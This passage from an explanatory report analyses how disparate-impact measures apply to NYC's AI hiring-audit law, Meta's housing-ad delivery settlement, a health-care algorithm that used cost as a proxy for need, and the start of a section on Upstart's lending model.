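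In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that he found the enforcement "ineffective". His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, while the city's department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In a summary that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, his office said the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

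DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reported that DiNapoli made 13 recommendations and that the department committed to adopting most of them. In January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper warned employers that enforcement could become stricter. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the median formula and the pooled data would still limit what those audits reveal.

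### What the published ratios show

Two studies counted ratios below 0.80. Wright and colleagues found nine among 386 ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53% of audits. The results differ largely because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. An audit in the city's format can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each had a nine-in-386 chance of falling below 0.80, independently of the rest, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. Gerchick and colleagues also covered another year of audits.

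All of the low ratios in Gerchick and colleagues' data came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. When the researchers treated each breakdown as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.80. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The rest showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if many of the low ratios came from chance in small groups.

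Some auditors also departed from the city's formula, which divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate and so never gives a ratio above 1.00. Yet 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1.00, in most cases because the auditor had divided by a different group's rate. Dividing by a lower rate raises every ratio in the comparison and can lift a ratio from below 0.80 to above it.

Missing data adds far more uncertainty. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If $s$ of a group's $n$ known applicants were selected and $x$ applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between

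$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

In another of the city's examples, the software selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. That ratio excludes 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and rejected, the ratio would be 0.51. If all 250 were Black and selected, it would be 1.27.

On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.80. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. Both figures use the worst possible selection rate for the unknown applicants, so they don't estimate how many tools fail. But an employer with a ratio of 0.84 and thousands of unknown applicants can't honestly claim that its software passes. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants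 was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

### Whether employers hid low ratios

Wright and colleagues found some evidence that employers withheld bad results. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 in two categories and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with nine low ratios out of 386.

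An employer's lawyer could reasonably advise against publishing an audit with a low impact ratio, since a fine of $1,500 a day is a smaller risk than a discrimination suit based on the employer's own figures. But withholding was far from universal, because more than half of the published audits in the larger study contained a low ratio. Estimating how common it was would require knowing how many audits employers commissioned.

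Neither study tested whether the ratios bunch just above 0.80. Such a test could help show whether employers withheld failing audits or developers adjusted their models until they passed. Either would leave too few ratios just below 0.80, but only adjusting the models would also create a surplus just above it. Gerchick and colleagues have released their data, so someone could run this test, but the result would be hard to interpret. Many audits combine jobs and employers, so a model tuned to 0.80 for one job could contribute to a combined ratio of 0.90. Some ratios also appear more than once. Audits of HireVue's software posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses.

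The audits also don't reliably show change over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period. Many audits also lacked a version number, so readers couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed its model or only the applicants were different.

### What disclosure has made possible

Most of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the law's aims but doubted that it worked. One called it "the first pancake", meaning a bad first attempt that has to come before better ones. Several said the law had given clients a reason to document their software and discuss its risks for the first time. These auditors aren't neutral, because they earn money from such work, and some found advising clients more lucrative than auditing them.

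A better defence of the law is that outsiders can now check what employers and vendors publish. Federal agencies usually need a complaint before they see an employer's selection rates, and the public rarely sees them. Gerchick and colleagues could detect every flaw they found, from random scores to wrong denominators, because the law had put the audits online. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also used published audits to draw lessons for other cities and states in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas, which developed software to help employers comply.

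Wright and colleagues suggest that a future law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would force employers with very low ratios to act, but it would also give vendors a stronger reason to choose favourable data and cutoffs. Requiring separate results for each large job, at the cutoff the employer actually uses, would make the published figures more useful without setting a minimum. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, which would make it harder for an employer to replace or remove an unfavourable audit.

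The law may have changed which hiring software some employers use, even if it has not changed what vendors build. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York but still used it elsewhere. The city does not require employers to publish impact ratios for human screeners, so it is unknown whether the company's New York applicants are better off.

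## Meta's housing advertisements: a settlement with numerical targets

The U.S. Justice Department and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed on a settlement with binding numerical targets. Meta would show each housing ad to an audience whose mix of sexes and races roughly matched that of the people eligible to see it, and an outside firm would check the results. New York City's law, which took effect a year later, made employers publish impact ratios but set no minimum. Meta's targets were not based on the four-fifths ratio, and a company can meet them without helping the people they were meant to protect.

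### How an ad aimed at everyone can miss a group

A real-estate agent who advertises a house on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults living nearby, and a budget. The budget rarely covers everyone in the audience, so Facebook decides who sees the ad. Whenever there is room for an ad on a user's screen, the ads aimed at her compete in an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

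$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}.$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually also sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf.

Suppose the bid is 10, the quality score is 0.05 and the best competing ad scores 0.20. For a user with a 2% predicted chance of clicking, the house ad scores 0.25, so she sees it. For a user with a 1% chance, it scores 0.15 and the other ad wins. A small difference in predicted clicks can therefore decide who sees the ad. If the predictions tend to be higher for white users than for Black users, most of the people who see the ad will be white, although the agent didn't ask for that.

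*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) established that Facebook's delivery was skewed in this way. The researchers bought ads, targeted them broadly and compared who received them. Running ads in pairs let them separate Facebook's choices from the advertiser's. Both an ad's content and its budget significantly affected the skew. Budget can matter because some users cost more to reach. If other advertisers bid heavily for women, for example, an ad with a small budget will mostly reach men.

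The government then ran its own test, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022). It placed more than 150 ads for real houses in two neighbouring New York towns, one more than 60% Black and the other more than 90% white. The audience lived near the towns and had equal numbers of Black and white users, with similar incomes, ages and sexes. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times, disproportionately showing white users houses in the white town and Black users houses in the Black town. The government called the steering "substantial and highly statistically significant" but did not say how large it was.

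Clicks are a proxy target here, because a person looking for a home needs to know what is available whether or not she resembles people who clicked before. The government also alleged that the click records were skewed. Until 2019, housing advertisers could exclude users through categories closely tied to race, religion or disability. Excluded users could not click on ads they never received, so a model trained on those records would underestimate their interest.

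### The settlement and its targets

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing ads. The department alleged that Facebook had let advertisers target by protected traits, that its tool for finding users similar to an advertiser's customers relied on those traits, and that its delivery algorithms did too. It claimed both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta denied liability and settled the same day, so no court ruled on the claims.

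The evidence about the second allegation shows that removing inputs can achieve little. To settle an earlier lawsuit, Facebook had agreed to stop using sex, age, ZIP code and other inputs in the tool for finding similar users. When testers gave the old tool an all-male list of customers, the ad's audience was 99% male. With the new tool, the audience was still more than 95% male. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing protected traits would not be enough.

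Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta stopped offering the tool for housing ads and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed. Meta took in about that much advertising revenue every 32 seconds in 2021. The agreement also imposed a more demanding obligation, requiring Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to narrow the gap between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who saw it.

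The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who saw more ads count for more. If $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of that weighted audience and $d_g$ is its share of the ad's impressions, meaning the number of times the ad appeared, then

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|.$$

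Variance here means the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the audience that saw the ad to match the eligible audience, not the statistical measure of spread. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience and women receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is 10%. Meta calculates it separately for sex and for race, using four racial categories (Black, Hispanic, white and other).

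In January 2023 the two sides agreed on what share of housing ads had to stay within 10% and within 5%, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the figures to the court. The targets rose in three steps. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, they were:

| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
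| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Slightly lower targets applied to all ads with at least 300 impressions. The results come from Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and that the Justice Department approved. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) confirmed that Meta had met every target in the first period, and *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirmed the same for the summer of 2024. When the final targets took effect at the end of 2023, Guidehouse found that 81.3% of ads with at least 300 impressions were within 10% on race, just above the target of 80.1%.

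Measuring each ad separately avoids the pooling that hid failures at Pymetrics, because an ad shown mostly to men cannot offset one shown mostly to women. But a variance of 10% can be a large disparity. In the example with equal numbers of eligible men and women, women see the ad at two-thirds of men's rate, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The measure is even looser for small groups. If Black users make up 10% of the eligible audience and none of them sees the ad, the variance is only 10% and the ad still counts towards the target. With a variance of 5%, they could receive half their proportional share.

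### How the system changes bids

For a housing ad, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Meta draws a sample of the eligible audience, usually about 6,000 users, and estimates its mix of sexes and races. Sex comes from users' profiles. Meta estimates race from surname and ZIP code, and assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability is above 50%.
2. As the ad runs, Meta counts its impressions by group and adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race.
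3. It compares the two distributions and calculates the variance.
4. When the ad next has a chance to appear, a learned model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user. It doesn't receive her sex or race. It predicts whether raising or lowering the bid for her would bring the audience closer to the target.
5. Meta multiplies the bid accordingly, runs the auction and later measures again.

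In the auction example, multiplying the bid by 1.6 for the user with a 1% chance of clicking raises the ad's score from 0.15 to 0.21, so she now sees the ad. Multiplying the bid by 0.7 for the user with a 2% chance lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.19, so she no longer sees it. Either change can reduce the variance, but only the first shows the ad to someone who would not otherwise have seen it.

The model can do this without knowing anyone's race because the summary contains proxy features. It uses them to learn which kinds of user tend to move the overall figures in the right direction, so proxies that once skewed the audience now help to balance it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as if Meta had used the demographic traits directly.

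The noise makes the measurements less certain. When Guidehouse had Meta process the same invented data 30 times, the measured variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. But on average the noise made the targets harder to meet, raising the mean variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cutting the share of ads within 5% from 54% to 33%.

Guidehouse's totals for real ads matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had calculated them from aggregated data that Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs. In 2024 Guidehouse found more ads just below the 5% and 10% thresholds than just above them. A system tuned to the thresholds would produce this pattern, but so would one that gave most ads a low variance and a few ads a high variance.

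### What the wording permits

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing ads. They first object that the settlement counts impressions, not people. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. They would instead measure reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

Every ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Since only 81% of the larger ads had to be within 10% on race, Meta could have left its biggest campaigns uncorrected. To see how much this might matter, the researchers analyzed about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions, whereas a random 19% would have accounted for only 19%.

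Nobody has shown that Meta favoured small ads in this way, and the reviewer's figures give a slight reason to doubt it. In mid-2024, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within 10% on race, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. If Meta had been neglecting larger ads, one might expect a lower percentage for them, although Meta could still have neglected the very largest campaigns without these figures showing it. Guidehouse could find out by comparing the sizes of the ads that met the threshold and those that did not, as the researchers recommend.

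The third objection is that the settlement permits levelling down, because it does not require total impressions to stay the same. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is half white and half Black, and each person who sees the ad sees it once.

| | White users reached | Black users reached | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Impressions move between groups | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
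| Levelling down | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 0% |

In the last row, 400 fewer white users see the ad, and the number of Black users who see it stays the same. If the advertiser spends $20 either way, the cost of reaching 1,000 people rises from $10 to $12.50. The variance would also be zero if the ad reached 700 people in each group, which would leave Black users worse off than before the correction.

Levelling down can sometimes help in housing. Only one household can buy a given house, so a Black buyer who sees the ad may benefit if fewer white buyers see it. The government also objected to steering because it reinforces segregation, which depends partly on who hears about homes in which neighbourhood. But levelling down does not help the Black users who never saw the ad, and neither argument applies if the number of Black users who see it also falls.

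Lawyer Mitra Ebadolahi (2025) sets out the criticisms for other lawyers and regulators in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written with feedback from two of the researchers. Ebadolahi adds that the system does not cover disability, national origin or combinations of race and sex.

### Tests on real ads

To test the system in practice, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad so that Meta would apply the system and once without the label. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, to an audience drawn from 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. With six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and sex, they had 36 pairs.

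In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, it was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 it fell below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to correct. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline by averaging the audiences of their own corrected ads, which biases the results in the system's favor because those ads tend to lie close to their own average. But a separate estimate, based on how many voters in each group Meta could match to accounts, gave almost the same baseline. The large change by race is therefore good evidence that the system worked as the settlement required.

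It also reduced the average number of people who saw each ad by 9.8%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. These are largely the same finding, because each ad had a fixed budget. The two versions of an ad went to different audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so some of the difference within any one pair could be chance. Anything else that Meta changes when an advertiser applies the housing label would also affect the comparison.

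The evidence of levelling down comes from the hair-product ad, which reached mostly Black users and women when the system was off. The system reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared in four of six pairs: all three comparisons of men and women, but only one of the three comparisons of Black and white users. In another of the racial comparisons, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. The researchers have shown that levelling down happened with one stereotyped product, but not how often it happened with housing ads. The fall in average reach across all 36 pairs is a better reason for concern because it does not depend on one ad.

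Meta had voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, where the settlement set no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as employment or credit, its audience was 55% to 60% Black, not far from the 60% to 65% without any label. The test covered one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the numerical targets changed what Meta's system did, and that the voluntary extension changed much less.

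To see whether the loss of reach was unavoidable, the researchers also divided the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. Splitting the budget doesn't guarantee equal impressions, and an ordinary housing advertiser can't do it because Meta no longer lets housing advertisers target by race or sex. The researchers suggest that Meta could split the budget for advertisers using its own estimates. That would mean sorting people by estimated race before delivering an ad, which is harder to defend against a claim of disparate treatment than adjusting bids from group totals. Still, the result shows that an ad can reach a balanced audience while losing fewer viewers than it does under Meta's system.

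In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), published two years before these tests, Meta acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups received an ad even when the advertiser had not targeted by sex, age or ZIP code. It said the system would bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. Meta presented the system as a fairer way to distribute ads that also protected privacy, and cited Guidehouse's reports as proof that it had met the agreed standards. The independent tests support Meta's claim that it met the standards. The dispute is over whether those standards measured access to housing ads, and who should bear the cost of meeting them.

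### After June 2026

The settlement and the court's power to enforce it both ended on 27 June 2026. The agreement no longer requires Meta to run the system, meet the targets or pay a reviewer. There appears to be no public record of whether Meta still does any of these things for housing ads. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from the reviewer, although the settlement required Meta and the reviewer to provide one every four months until it expired.

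The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. The government gave up the claims it had when the settlement took effect in 2022, and it promised not to sue over the same allegations during the four-year term. That promise has now lapsed, so the government could bring a new case about how Meta has delivered housing ads since 2022.

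## A health algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

Meta's targets treated every eligible user as having an equal claim to see a housing ad, but patients don't have equal claims to extra medical help because some are much sicker than others. In 2019 researchers found that a widely used health algorithm selected Black patients for extra help at a higher rate than white patients, yet passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose.

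### The programme and the score

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the scores that one such tool gave to primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. It compared 6,079 Black patients (11,929 patient-years of data) with 43,539 white patients (88,080 patient-years), all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to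 enrol them.

The tool predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, using data such as age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Cost was a proxy for the need for care. It seemed a reasonable choice because insurers already record costs, sicker patients usually cost more, and the programme existed partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one.

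### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers also had medical records, so they could compare the scores with how ill the patients were. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Going by earlier clinical trials and long-term studies, the difference in blood pressure corresponds to a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the difference in blood sugar to a 30% difference.

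Let $R$ be the score, $C$ the patient's actual cost and $H$ the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers found that

$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{white}] \quad \text{but} \quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{white}].$$

Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

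This is because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists, but they needed more emergency care and dialysis. The researchers say the likely causes include transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

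Suppose each condition costs $s$ for a white patient and $(1-d)s$ for a Black patient. Two patients with equal predicted costs then have

$$H_{\text{Black}} = \frac{H_{\text{white}}}{1-d}.$$

If $d$ is a fifth, a Black patient must have 25% more conditions than a white patient to get the same score, which is close to the gap at the 97th percentile. Predicting cost more accurately would not have closed this gap. Adding race to the inputs would not have helped much either, because the scores already predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

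Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair to be swapped were equally healthy. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

That figure is more useful as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what a repaired model would do. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance, and it never added a sick white patient from below the threshold. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group.

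### What the four-fifths test would have found

No agency would have applied the 1978 guidelines to a health programme, but the published figures are enough to work out the ratio. The sample had 100,009 patient-years, so about 3,000 were above the 97th percentile.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-years in the sample | 11,929 | 88,080 |
| Share of those selected | 17.7% | 82.3% |
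| Number selected, out of 3,000 | 531 | 2,469 |
| Selection rate | 4.45% | 2.80% |

Black patients had the higher selection rate, so their impact ratio is 1.00. The ratio for white patients is 2.80 / 4.45 = 0.63, regardless of the exact number selected, so the test would have indicated adverse impact on white patients. In the version of the test that divides the minority's rate by the majority's, the ratio is 1.59 and the tool passes.

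The simulated correction makes the ratio of selection rates much worse. Black patients would make up 46.5% of those selected. The selection rates would be 11.7% for Black patients and 1.8% for white patients, a white-to-Black ratio of 0.16.

Black patients averaged 1.90 active conditions and white patients 1.20, so equal selection rates were the wrong goal. A rough adjustment for need would also have missed the problem. Multiplying those averages by patient-years gives Black patients about 17.7% of all active conditions in the sample, the same as their share of the patients selected. But the programme is meant for the sickest few, and a modest difference between two groups' averages usually means a large difference in their rates of extreme illness.

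The researchers saw the harm only when they compared the health of people with the same score, and a ratio of selection rates doesn't take health into account.

### Choosing a different target

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and tested them on a third of the data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. The last column assumes that the test data had the same racial mix as the whole sample.

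| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share | White selection rate / Black selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% | 0.83 |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% | 0.51 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% | 0.37 |

Only the cost model passes the four-fifths test, and it is the worst of the three at finding illness. A developer required to keep the ratio above 0.80 would have had to reject the other two models. Nothing suggests that this manufacturer considered the ratio, since cost was already the industry's usual target.

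Care management programmes work mainly by preventing emergency visits and hospital stays, the costs of which are called avoidable costs. By that measure, the model trained on chronic conditions did almost as well as the cost model (18.2% against 18.7%), and the patients it selected had 41% more of the chronic conditions. The hospital would have lost very little by changing the target, unless its goal was simply to find expensive patients.

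Doctors did not correct for the tool's use of cost in place of need. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The difference was not statistically significant. Within each band of scores, choosing the patients predicted to have the most health conditions would have raised the share to 26.9%.

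Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the inputs and training process but predicting a combination of health and cost. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

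Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the measure of bias counts chronic conditions and the new target included a prediction of health. Better results on blood pressure or kidney function would have been stronger evidence. Recorded conditions are also a proxy for illness, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases. If undiagnosed disease is more common among Black patients, even the new target understates their need. The 84% came from a test on past data, and at the time of publication the researchers and the manufacturer were still developing a version for use with patients.

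Even so, the paper changed what this manufacturer tried to build, and it did so without a numerical target for selection. The fix did not need race as an input, so it avoided the most obvious disparate treatment problem.

Many other models have targets with the same weakness. Hiring software, for example, may predict supervisors' ratings, which reflect supervisors' prejudices. A tenant-screening score such as SafeRent's may have the same weakness if credit history is a poor guide to who will pay the rent. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) has developers check whether their prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Doing this honestly for the health algorithm would have been more useful than calculating any selection rate.

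### New York's letter and the federal rule

The tool was Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, according to MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019). On 25 October 2019, within a day of the paper's publication, New York State's financial services superintendent, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. Government Technology reported that they told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

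In their letter, the officials called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. They based this on a state ban on insurers relying on a discriminatory algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The paper had already given them evidence that equally ill patients were treated unequally, so they did not have to start from a gap in selection rates. If they had asked only for selection rates, UnitedHealth could have truthfully replied that the tool favoured Black patients.

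The same financial services department issued guidance in July 2024 on how insurers use outside data and AI in underwriting and pricing. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, insurers must check that a system does not unfairly discriminate between "similarly situated individuals". This wording would suit the Impact Pro problem because equally ill patients would be similarly situated, but the guidance doesn't cover care management. Insurers must also look for a less biased alternative, but only if their assessment shows a disproportionate impact on a group. An insurer that measured impact by selection rates could stop before that step.

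In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and § 92.210 of the rule applies that ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers both software and paper flowcharts. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that the term includes tools for assessing patients' health and deciding who is eligible for certain care, so a care management score would probably count.

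Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability", as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. For each such tool, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, according to an official *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*. The provisions on tools were due to take effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's guidance for health-care clients, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

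This duty depends on a tool's inputs, but the problem with Impact Pro was what it predicted. A hospital would have had to examine the tool because it used age and sex, and might then have noticed the racial disparity. If the manufacturer had removed age and sex, the duty to identify the tool could have disappeared while the disparity remained. The general ban would still have applied. Swisher notes in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that HHS declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly in the rule.

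Section 92.210 was still in the federal code in February 2026, and eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) still listed the part containing it that July. But later in 2026 HHS weakened related civil rights law. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that a final rule ended the department's use of disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department had rescinded its own rule in July.

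The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue under Title VI's disparate impact regulations, so patients had depended on the government to enforce them. Because Section 1557 borrows its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, the change could also make it harder to argue that a tool violates § 92.210 when nobody intended the disparity.

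### Whether unequal need could support a claim

Where disparate impact law still applies, a plaintiff would have to persuade a court to compare equally ill patients instead of all patients. Suppose a programme selects only seriously ill people, and serious illness is twice as common among Black patients as among white patients.

| | Black patients selected | White patients selected | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
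|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 0.83 |
| Seriously ill patients | 60 of 200 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 |

The programme passes in the first row and fails badly in the second. Employment law offers some support for using the second. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a case about intentional discrimination, the Supreme Court compared a district's teachers with other qualified teachers instead of the general population. Here, serious illness would be the equivalent of a qualification. *Teal* also offers support, because the Court held that good results for a group did not excuse a barrier that had stopped some of its members. But Winnie Teal could show unequal pass rates on the test itself, while a patient rejected by Impact Pro could show a gap only if the court first accepted her measure of need.

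The hospital would dispute that measure, because illness has no single correct scale. The plaintiff's best answer would be that the disparity appeared in both the number of conditions patients had and their laboratory results for several diseases. She would also need the scores and medical records of thousands of other patients. The researchers got theirs by working with a hospital, but a plaintiff would need a court order or an unusually cooperative defendant.

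If she got that far, the rest of the case might be easier. The hospital could argue that the programme was meant to save money and that the tool predicted costs accurately for everyone. In *Jones*, high overall accuracy was enough to establish business necessity. But the patients selected by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for more of the costs that such programmes can prevent, and a larger share of them were Black. This is unusually strong evidence of a less discriminatory alternative, because the hospital could adopt that model without sacrificing the programme's purpose.

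A hospital that fixed its tool could still face a claim of discrimination if a court looked only at selection rates. The model trained on chronic conditions selected White patients at 0.37 times the rate of Black patients, which would look like strong evidence of adverse impact. The hospital could defend the model by showing that it selected patients according to illness, which is the same kind of evidence the Black plaintiff had needed to challenge the old model.

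Replacing the four-fifths rule with another threshold based on race and selection would not solve this. Swisher cites the health algorithm as an example of discrimination that existing doctrine struggles to catch. He proposes presuming discrimination when the mutual information between a model's classifications and a protected trait, meaning how much one reveals about the other, exceeds a set level. In the hospital's data, whether the tool had selected a patient revealed very little about the patient's race. The simulated correction would raise the mutual information more than twentyfold, so any threshold strict enough to flag the original tool would also flag the corrected one.

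## Upstart and student lending: looking for a less discriminatory model

A court that compared only selection rates would have objected more to the corrected health algorithm than to the original. The third step of a disparate impact case, the search for a less discriminatory alternative, can avoid this mistake because it compares models with each other rather than with a fixed threshold. A lender could therefore lose even though its impact ratio was 0.85, if an equally useful model reached 0.92. It could also win with a ratio of 0.60 if nobody could find a less discriminatory model that worked as well.

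Few plaintiffs reach this stage, and companies rarely publish their own searches for less discriminatory models. Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, is an exception. Between 2020 and 2024, it let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax test its model and look for a less discriminatory one.

### Why equally accurate models can differ

Suppose 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people apply for loans, and 800 of the white applicants and 700 of the Black applicants would repay. A lender can choose between two models.

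| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 850 | 770 |
| Black applicants approved | 590 | 670 |
| Impact ratio | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Good borrowers rejected | 50 white, 130 Black | 90 white, 90 Black |
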